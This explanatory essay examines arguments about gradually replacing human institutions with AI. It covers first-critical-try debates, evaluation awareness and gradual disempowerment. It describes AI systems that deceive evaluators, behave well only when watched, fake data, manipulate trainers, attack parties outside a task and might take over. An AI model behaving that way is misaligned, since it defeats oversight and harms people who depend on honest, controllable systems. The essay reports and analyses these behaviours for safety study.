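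The most practical objection is that real AI systems aren't copies of anyone. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tried to create "digital twins" of people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put new questions to both the person and the twin. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 73.4% for the same model with no information about the person. The twins also varied less than the people did. This is the loss of diversity that also leads AI reviewers to make the same mistakes.

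People with unusual personalities may be especially hard to copy. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read a person's social-media posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as that person would. For people with very high or very low scores, the models' answers often stayed near the middle of the scale. The study used older models such as GPT-4, and newer ones might do better.

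Part of the problem is that developers don't train ordinary models to copy individual people. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on decisions that the same people had made in several tasks. It was better than off-the-shelf models at predicting how new people would act in one task from their behaviour in another. Copies could therefore improve if developers worked on them, but developers have more reason to build agents that do the job better than the person did.

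According to the essay, imitators should be fairly easy to make once AI is slightly superhuman, by limiting a stronger system to human-level ability. That may be true, but an insurer offered both would probably choose the stronger system. The essay warns against building opaque superhuman AI but leaves for later the question of how to stop people from building it.

A last objection is that human institutions are hardly aligned themselves, and an exact copy of a corrupt government would be corrupt. The author accepted this but replied that the result would be no worse than what we would get without AI.

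### What survives

The argument shows that if someone could build exact enough copies of people, and used nothing more powerful, a machine organisation could act much as its human predecessor did. One critic suggested restating it in roughly this way, and added that politics and the need to stop others from building something more dangerous would remain. Even then, the argument covers only what the organisation does, not the wages and bargaining power that people lose when it no longer needs them.

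The n × e limit is the useful part for a real firm, but testing one step at a time doesn't make that limit very reassuring. If the insurer checks 10,000 claims before and after each replacement, it will usually notice a shift of 1.2 percentage points or more. Over 100 replacements, shifts just below that size could add up to more than 100 points, so passing every test guarantees nothing about the total. Comparing the final system directly with the original team, using the same number of claims, would usually reveal a total shift of 1.2 points.

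To make that comparison, the insurer could leave a random tenth of its claims with an all-human team throughout. Old records are a poorer baseline because the mix of claims changes over the years. The human team would cost money, and managers would be tempted to close it once the AI looked reliable. The insurer would also learn little about rare disasters, because an event that happens once in 20 years leaves too few cases to compare.

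## The case against: early stages may not test the last

An insurer that compares its AI systems with an all-human team learns only how those systems behave while managers can still switch them off. Critics of gradual substitution say that all evidence from early stages has this limitation. At some later stage, people may no longer be able to stop a misbehaving system, and a system that behaved well under human control may not continue to do so. Adding more small steps before that stage won't help much if none of them resembles it.

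### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in the 2022 list *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this argument central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which splits the future into Before and After. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. After, a superintelligence could kill everyone if it tried, so it must never try. Developers have to align AI Before, when they can't thoroughly test whether the alignment will hold After.

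The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, gives the example of deciding whether to make your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him the mock dictator of your town, but the townspeople would be watching, and they could still beat him up and deny him the real job. His good behaviour there would tell you little about what he would do with an army. In a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that lending someone ten dollars won't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because the larger sum gives them a different opportunity even if they haven't changed.

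Researchers could try to make an AI system falsely believe it has an opportunity to take over. According to the supplement, this works only on systems weak enough to fool, while the alignment has to hold in systems that can tell a real opportunity from a fake one.

People can still learn from early systems. Yudkowsky compares AI to space probes, whose designers learn a great deal on the ground but still lose some of them. NASA tested the Mars Observer, knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes. It still lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and built up over eleven months in space.

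The Viking 1 lander is a closer parallel to gradual substitution, because its engineers could send it corrections from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update for the battery software. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander never received another one. A company could make a similar mistake by letting AI agents maintain the system it uses to undo their changes.

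Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), points out that having only one try isn't always alarming. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water could contain deadly poison, but hardly anyone worries because it is almost certainly safe. People also sometimes get very hard things, such as the moon landing, right the first time after practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. So the critics must also argue that safe conditions can't be similar enough for AI.

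Carlsmith ties the critical try to the moment when AI could disempower humanity if it tried, and describes four ways this could become possible. One agent might be able to do it alone, several might do it by coordinating, or enough agents might each grab power without coordinating, over either a short period or a long one. The cases with many agents are especially relevant to gradual substitution, since an economy run by AI has no single agent to test. Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let one agent become that powerful. But they may need other AI agents to hold it in check, and those agents together might then be able to take over. People may not know when they have reached this point, and an ordinary step could take them there, such as one more army adopting the same agents.

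OpenAI's defence of iterative deployment relies on progress being continuous. MIRI's reply, which is one author's view and not the whole institute's, is that "continuous" only means progress follows the existing trend, and a trend can be very fast. OpenAI itself expects that within a few years AI will begin to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s. People could see such changes coming and still have too little time to respond.

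In its reply, MIRI also asks where the last safe step is. OpenAI hopes that a powerful AI system will help solve the alignment problem, so it needs one capable enough to help but not to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where either threshold lies, how far apart they are, or whether they differ at all. MIRI concludes that OpenAI has to show its plan is safe, and that critics don't have to prove it will fail. This argument concerns the burden of proof and is not evidence that the two thresholds are close together.

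### How patches could hide a fault

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky tells a story about how people might pass the last safe step without noticing. It begins with companies using AI for customer service. The systems give customers false information about products, explain how to do dangerous things and sometimes insult people. Developers recreate these situations, penalise the bad answers and reward better ones. The problems become much rarer, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety, since companies need safe products to make money.

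Later, AI systems do much of the world's scientific research, and their faults are more serious. Some fake data to make new algorithms look better than old ones. Some that are told to make money break into other people's bank accounts. Others manipulate the people who train them. The companies respond as before, with more penalties and more simulated temptations, and again the known incidents become rarer. A supporter of faster progress points to a chart that shows incidents falling as the systems get more powerful, and argues that a big enough model should essentially never cause one.

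The chart is accurate, but it has at least three explanations. Training may have made the systems more honest, better at deceiving people, or better at judging when they would get caught. Reviewers who penalise the false answers they notice may teach a system to avoid all falsehoods, or only the noticeable ones. In the story, the systems go from stealing whenever they can to stealing only when nobody will ever find out. Taking control away from people is the most reliable way for a system to escape punishment permanently.

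Karnofsky compares an AI system that hides its misbehaviour well to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years because his doping operation was unusually sophisticated. Good auditing could make a system behave well simply because it would probably get caught otherwise. That would be useful while people were in charge, but the system might behave differently once they weren't. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who judged his daughters' loyalty while he still had a kingdom to give away.

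The story includes stronger warnings, such as a theft in which a bank's own AI systems disable its security. But by the time anyone has diagnosed one incident, developers have greatly improved the AI behind it, and AI controls more of the economy. Karnofsky says the details are very unlikely to match the future and that the argument is far from watertight. Training by reward and penalty might work. Still, the story shows that we can't tell from a falling number of incidents which of the three explanations is true.

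### What twenty passed tests are worth

How reassuring a clean record should be depends on how a dangerous system would have done on the same tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous in the critics' sense, meaning that it misbehaves only when it has real power. Let q be the probability that a dangerous system passes any one test, and assume that safe systems always pass and that the results are independent. After n passes, Bayes' rule gives

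chance that it is dangerous = 0.1 × qⁿ / (0.1 × qⁿ + 0.9)

If a dangerous system is certain to pass every test, q is 1 and the chance that the system is dangerous stays at 10%, whether it passes 20 tests or 20,000. If q is 0.8, a dangerous system would pass all 20 tests only about 1.2% of the time, so 20 passes cut the chance that the system is dangerous to about 0.13%, or 1 in 780. The dispute between Yudkowsky and OpenAI is largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

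Other assumptions give results in between.

| How a dangerous system would do on the tests | Chance that the system is dangerous after 20 passes |
|---|---|
| Certain to pass them all | 10% |
| 99% likely to pass each one | 8.3% |
| 80% likely to pass the first, then certain to pass the rest because they are so similar | 8.2% |
| Even odds of being certain to pass or 80% likely to pass each one | 5.3% |
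| 80% likely to pass each one | 0.13% |

An evaluator who thinks the two original cases are equally likely ends up at 5.3%. Almost all of that is the chance that the system is dangerous in a way these tests can't reveal, so more tests of the same kind will barely lower it. Twenty versions of one test also provide little more evidence than one. If developers retrain a system after a failure and rerun the same test, a pass may only mean that they have raised q. They would learn more from tests they had kept out of training.

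### Whether models behave differently when tested

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which were tests. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen piece of real use, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models in the study.

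It is hard to persuade a model that a test is real. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that when researchers told models they were dealing with real users, the models' estimated probability of being in a test was still between 15% and 55%. Reading what models write is also not enough to tell whether they have recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, but no more than about 6% of any model's answers showed even a weak sign that it had recognised a test.

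A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one, and Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. One study they review found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Others found that such reasoning made a model refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions. In another, models got better safety scores after researchers trained them on documents about how safety tests work, even though the models never said they were in a test.

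Models' awareness of being tested has already affected safety assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to this awareness. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator has since declined to give any alignment assessment of a leading model, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

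The clearest 2026 example looks a lot like Karnofsky's chart. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put models through 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often the models tried to attack parties outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test.

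Models also make the opposite mistake. In an incident that led to the investigation, Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated. In reconstructions of the incident, most of the models tested often continued an attack that they said, when asked separately, would harm a real person. So a model's answers about what is harmful may not predict what it does during a long task.

Some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the tasks evaluators most want to test are high-stakes ones that nobody yet gives to AI, so a model has good reason to think it is in a test. The same suspicion may arise if these tasks later occur in real use, in which case the test would still be a fair guide. Gradual substitution helps because a job that AI already does makes a more believable test, but it can't do this for a level of power that no AI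 system has yet had.

Models still fail many tests, so these results don't show that a dangerous system would certainly pass. But they suggest that q may be rising as models improve, and that tests that look alike to a model provide less evidence than their number implies.

### Making the handover safer

The critical try matters most at the handover to AI systems, which Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls "deference". Under full deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and choosing a strategy. People couldn't stop these systems if they turned out to be badly misaligned.

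The handover can also be partial. People might let AI systems run alignment research without close checking but keep strategic decisions for themselves until later systems have better judgement.

Redwood Research recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to do safety research and planning, probably about as capable as top human experts. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be *scheming* (hiding their real aims until they can act on them). They might still work more than 30 times as fast as people, so there would be little reason to start with smarter ones. Redwood also warns against delaying the handover while continuing to build more powerful AI. The delay may feel cautious, but it could mean eventually handing over to a more dangerous system.

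Before trusting any behavioural test, developers should rule out anything that would make it misleading, such as scheming, tampering with the training data, or behaviour that changes because the test is obvious. They also need to build tests for judgement and alignment, and to improve the systems' results without merely training them to pass. The post says this work is probably worth starting before they have ruled out scheming, although lessons from systems that turn out to be scheming may not carry over to ones that aren't. All of this takes time, and the post says it would be much better to gain more time than to hand over in a rush.

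The first systems can be imperfect as long as they are good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser, a condition the post calls the "Basin of Good Deference". If each generation passes on 80% of its predecessor's misalignment, only about 11% is left after ten generations. If each passes on 120%, the misalignment grows about sixfold over the same period. In the first case later steps repair the flaws of earlier ones, whereas in the replacement argument we could rely only on the total error staying below n × e.

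The post's guess is that after a good start, the systems would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. But this assumes that the systems aren't scheming, and the post says that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that testing could confirm this assumption, so the estimate doesn't resolve their objection.

### Would the warnings come first?

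Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, rejects the split between Before and After in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Barak argues that in practice there would be many Bobs. They would start as interns, move up to junior and then senior jobs, manage teams of other Bobs, and perhaps run a real town and then a province before any of them ran a country. To surprise everyone at the end, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks it far more likely that people would see larger and larger failures. If things still went badly, Barak writes, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

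This is a good reason to doubt that q is 1 today. Deception is a skill, and current models are unreliable at most skills. But failures may become invisible while they still matter, according to a reply in the discussion under the post. One commenter imagines that AI systems above some level of capability can reliably hide their aims, and that a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could catch and study schemers below the first level, but their methods would have to work all the way up to the second. Between the two levels, researchers would see no sign of scheming even if it were happening.

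Barak doubts that a system would care only about a later generation's takeover and do nothing for itself in the meantime. The commenter answers that it might, if AI systems of different generations saw themselves as allies. If they don't, a gradual path has an advantage. Another participant suggests that a system with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects more capable systems to come later. Such an attempt would probably fail, and everyone would see it.

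Much of the disagreement is about how far lessons from early AI systems apply to later ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability*, expects researchers to learn a great deal by experimenting on earlier systems and seeing what fails. A commenter on Barak's post notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky thinks the move from weak AI to superintelligence is a far bigger change than sending a tested probe into space. Neither comparison shows how big the change will be for AI, which nobody has measured.

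AI labour could help with the checking. Barak expects more powerful AI to make the people who use it better at defending themselves and at research on controlling AI. Redwood Research wants to use huge amounts of supervised AI work to prepare for the handover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in another part of their supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, that training can make AI seem friendly in situations like those it trained on without making it friendly in new ones. In that case, the AI checkers might have the same hidden fault as the systems they check. AI labour would still help if it produced new kinds of test or better ways to read a model's internal activity, but running the existing tests more often would add much less.

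A Lawfare review of the book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A gradual path makes it more likely that something instructive will happen in that period, but that helps only if people respond with more than another patch. Barak accepts that they might "explain away" the failures and "still end up in a very bad place".

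## The case against: losing influence without a failed step

Suppose the tests work, and every AI system the insurer buys pays claims correctly, hides nothing and does what the insurer's managers ask. The insurer has still replaced 1,000 employees. They can no longer threaten to strike, and the government no longer collects income tax on their wages. If most employers do the same, people could lose much of their influence over society without any AI system misbehaving.

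The term *gradual disempowerment* comes from a 2025 paper of the same name by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. It means a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published a version that July as a position paper, a category for papers that defend a view. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible and might even end in human extinction. People and institutions following their ordinary incentives would be enough to cause it, without a sudden jump in capability or a plot by AI systems.

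### Implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. They think today's large institutions are fairly aligned, though not necessarily just. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also have *implicit alignment*, a tendency to serve people even without such effort, because they need people's work, taxes and consent.

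A factory owner who doesn't care about the workers still has to pay them enough that they turn up, and a dictator still has to keep the army loyal. Every economy and state so far has needed people, so we can easily credit good laws or good leaders for benefits that people received because they were needed.

The deliberate methods people use to influence institutions often also rely on those institutions needing human work. A strike hurts an employer only if the strikers are hard to replace. If AI can do their work, the law may still protect the right to strike, but a strike will achieve little. Votes depend less directly on work, since a pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is over whether votes and property rights would remain effective once institutions no longer needed human work.

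AI could also strengthen the bad incentives that institutions already have. A company that sells a harmful product today has trouble hiring some of the people it wants, because they would rather work elsewhere, but it could easily hire competent AI workers.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and workers have received about 60% of GDP as pay for over a century. So the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. Farmers, shippers and baristas work mainly for their own benefit, yet a customer can reliably buy a cup. Customers have money to spend mainly because somebody pays them to work.

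Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sum to do. AI may eventually do both. If it takes over most work, money will stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms will have less reason to produce what workers want.

People could lose economic influence while getting richer, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. Suppose workers earn 60% of the income in a $100 billion economy. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, while the workers' share falls to 10%. Their total pay rises from $60 billion to $100 billion, so they can buy more if prices stay the same. But 90% of income now goes to the owners of AI systems and other capital, and businesses will mostly build what those owners want. A government that looked only at living standards would see an improvement.

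The worse case is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy, which would make food and housing expensive even as entertainment became almost free. Suppliers might also stop maintaining the infrastructure people rely on, because people would no longer account for much of the spending.

The paper includes a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. While some essential tasks still need people, cheap AI work makes those tasks more valuable. Once few such tasks are left, workers have little bargaining power. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how a society could see pay rise in the early stages of substitution and wrongly expect the same from the later ones.

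Current rules and expectations also favour replacing people with AI. An employer has to follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for a person, but has few equivalent obligations for an AI system. People who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, so employers find fewer qualified people and turn to AI sooner.

### Culture

The paper uses ideas from evolutionary theory to explain culture. Ideas, customs and works of art compete to spread, and until now they have all needed people to spread them. Recipes and ways of settling disputes often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideologies spread too, but those that badly damaged their followers tended to disappear when their communities lost out to others. People also guide culture deliberately, for example through schools and criticism.

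AI systems can now create and recommend cultural works, and they increasingly take part in conversations. An idea could therefore spread because it is easy for AI systems to interpret or pass on, whether or not it helps anyone. An ideology that no longer needed human followers could do people much more harm without dying out.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally manipulative persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Even Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, could behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because people found it fascinating, so the example shows only that machines can help a cultural pattern survive.

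A separate worry is that AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise and resist them. Societies have taken decades to learn how to deal with spam and addictive social media.

A marginal culture can still flourish. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and a wider audience than ever, while their cultures have little influence on the states they live in. The paper suggests that human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position.

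The cultural argument seems the least secure of the paper's three cases because it relies on an analogy with evolution, whereas wages and spending can be measured. The paper also acknowledges that culture shapes what people want, which makes it hard to tell whether a culture has stopped serving people or people have simply changed.

### The state

States have relied on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive. Rulers who need skilled workers have a reason to build schools, and those who need a motivated army have a reason to extend political rights. According to their paper, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy within two generations.

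The same reliance limits what a government can do to its people. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use discretion when applying a harsh law. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people have families.

AI could weaken each of these limits. A government that taxed AI profits would depend less on its citizens' earnings. It could patrol with machines that don't refuse orders, and use AI surveillance to stop protests before they begin. Politicians might still win elections and pass laws, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. If crime fell and public services improved, many citizens would see no reason to object.

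### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend less than others on their citizens' work because they get much of their revenue from selling a resource, usually oil. Kulveit and colleagues say that people in these *rentier states* take less part in politics because the government doesn't tax them, and that the government can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, make the same comparison and warn that a state that taxes AI instead of workers may lose its incentive to look after its people.

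Irwin and colleagues also give a formula, taken from the economists Korinek and Lockwood, for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of all income, the government can raise at most 46% of GDP from them. That maximum falls to 9.5% if workers receive 10% of income. A government would therefore have to find most of its money elsewhere long before work disappeared, and AI profits would be an obvious source.

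The comparison with oil states holds best for this change in revenue. A government whose income doesn't depend on its citizens can lose their cooperation and still pay its bills. People can also live comfortably with little political influence, as citizens of several Gulf monarchies do.

The comparison with oil states understates the risk in one respect. A highly automated state might not need the cooperation of many people, whereas even the richest oil state does, because oil pays for soldiers and officials but doesn't replace them.

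In another respect, the comparison with oil states is too gloomy. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a new source of revenue, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither its citizens' labour nor their taxes.

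Governments can also choose what to tax. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on *tokens*, the units of text or other data that a model processes. Each country would tax the AI used there, even if the model ran elsewhere, and only final consumers would pay. Revenue would then depend on people's spending, which would give the government a reason to keep them able to spend. But if most people lived on government payments, much of the revenue would be money the government had paid them.

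### How pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the damage can spread through the same connections that might let the economy, culture and the state keep one another in check. Governments regulate companies and public opinion influences governments, but the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Most of the largest social media sites now belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

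Suppose a group of banks and insurers saves money by replacing staff with AI, then spends some of it lobbying against limits on AI in finance. The government drops the limits, and more firms replace their staff. Unions lose members, so politicians hear less from workers and relatively more from the companies. The companies advertise AI service as modern and human service as slow, and customers begin to agree. Each change makes the next one easier, even though nobody in this example wants people in general to lose influence.

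Fixing a problem in one area can create a weakness in another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would depend for their living on a government that needed very little from them. In the paper's terms, the burden of aligning the economy would move to the state. Similarly, a government with the power to block harmful AI content would also have more power to silence its critics.

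This is a good reason to judge remedies together, but it doesn't show that they all fail. A country could, for example, give its citizens shares in AI companies instead of monthly payments. A government could confiscate the shares, but that would be more visible than letting a payment fall behind prices.

### Christiano's slow failure

Kulveit and colleagues trace part of their argument to Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). The first half of the post describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. In the second half, systems that happen to seek influence become more common and eventually come into conflict with people. Christiano thought AI catastrophe probably wouldn't involve a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise.

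*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the reasoning behind the slow scenario, though it doubts the scenario is likely enough to worry about. On this reasoning, easily measured goals are always easier to pursue than other goals, but the difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. As AI gets more powerful, it pursues measurable goals well past the point where they match what people want.

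The insurer could fail in this way if it told its agents to raise customer satisfaction scores. At first the agents might answer faster and explain decisions better. Later they might learn which phrases make customers feel well treated even when the company underpays them. The score would rise every quarter, and managers who relied on it would have no reason to intervene.

In the discussion under the post, Christiano says the scenario describes what happens if developers don't solve "intent alignment", which means making AI systems that try to do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose influence even if each system follows its instructions. They share Christiano's concern that AI work may become too fast, extensive and complicated for people to oversee.

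The slow stage may not last long. Christiano expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before a much faster transformation, so an onlooker might barely notice the period in which people could still have changed course. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, thought the middle stage would be unstable. In his view, people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI and undo earlier damage, such as manipulative social media, or lose the power to do so and soon lose nearly all control. Christiano's median outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

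If Shulman is right, gradual disempowerment is more likely to be a short period in which events determine who has control afterwards than a long decline. The steps could still be small, but they might come too quickly for a legislature that takes several years to pass a law.

### Would owners and voters give up control?

Critics of the paper doubt that people with power would let themselves lose it. Shareholders own companies, and voters choose governments. If alignment works, each of them could have an AI adviser that is loyal to them personally. Before a board put AI in charge of a company, its members could ask their advisers whether they would still control it in ten years. If the answer was no, they would choose another arrangement. This wouldn't require cooperation or public spirit, since each person would be protecting their own position. Keeping everyone else alive wouldn't cost much.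 One critic estimates that feeding all of humanity takes about 1% of world GDP, and the share would be smaller in a richer world.

Defenders of the paper reply that leaders have less freedom than this suggests. A chief executive who puts human control ahead of growth may soon lose the job. Legal ownership may not protect people's influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

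Advice is also most useful to someone who can act on it alone. An AI adviser can tell each of ten million voters that they are losing influence, but each of them still has only one vote. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that represent people's interests as an idea worth developing. But even perfectly loyal delegates might fail if the people they represented had little left to bargain with.

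A key disagreement is whether keeping people in control sets a company back once or every year. Suppose one of two equal companies gives up 10% of its resources to make sure that people stay in charge. If it does this once and then grows as fast as its rival, it will stay 90% as large. If it loses 10% relative to the rival every year, it will be about 12% as large after 20 years. Critics tend to expect a one-time loss, because an AI system could compete as hard as any other and still let its owners decide how to use the profits. Defenders expect a recurring loss, because people take hours or weeks to make decisions that AI systems could make in seconds.

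Pensioners are a partial test of how much influence votes give people who don't work. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote, so votes do seem to carry some influence of their own. But these states still need the work of pensioners' children, and the soldiers and officials who carry out the law may want their own parents to be looked after.

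Even if the critics are right, most people might not be reassured, because control could stay with very few people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For someone who loses a job and owns no shares, it may make little difference whether influence passes to AI systems or to the handful of people who own them. But the difference matters a great deal for the remedy, because limits on what AI may decide would do little to stop a small group from using obedient AI to take power.

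The same critique argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and better decisions could give them more control over what happens to them. A patient who lets a good surgeon operate plausibly gains control in this way, but the patient can choose another surgeon next time. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a loss of influence that people can't reverse.

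### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička says gradual scenarios treat society as a passive onlooker, describing many ways one loss of influence leads to another but not the resistance such losses would probably provoke.

English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and a strike by Hollywood writers who demanded rules on its use. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers. Countries will react differently too. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's tradition of protecting workers could soften the shock there, so a uniform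 worldwide decline is unlikely.

Jedlička therefore expects interruptions and abrupt changes rather than a smooth decline. The paper proposes the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. This could happen without a sudden change in AI capability, because people might act on the belief that such AI is coming. Their reaction could speed up, slow or stop its development.

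This corrects a weakness in the original argument, which mentions revolt mainly to explain how AI surveillance might prevent it. But Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. Strikes also give workers power only while their employer still needs them, and the economic model suggests that this may be when their wages are rising and they feel least inclined to strike.

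*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly raises the possibility that people could respond to problems as they emerge. They could, provided they recognise a problem while their votes and work still give them the power to fix it. Neither side has shown how long people would keep that power.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Nobody has measured gradual disempowerment directly. The closest large study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

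In the study, people are *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature against their own values, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

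A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude models screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

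| What the study found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs of beliefs actually distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions actually distorted | 0.018% |
| Signs of value judgements actually distorted | None detected |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

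Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. Another possible explanation is a change in who gave ratings. For example, as models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample. The researchers couldn't attribute the increase to any single cause.

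Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. A company that trained its models directly on those ratings could make the problem worse just by giving customers what they liked, the kind of ordinary incentive Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. However, the researchers also tested a standard *preference model*, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Using it to choose answers did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

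The study is limited evidence about society because its definition allows people to be empowered in almost any situation, even prison, if they understand it and act on their values. A programmer who loses a job to AI and understands why would not count as disempowered. Software development, where AI has gone furthest in replacing human labour, also had some of the lowest rates of disempowerment in the study. The low rates are therefore little reassurance to anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, and the rising trend doesn't confirm that it is happening.

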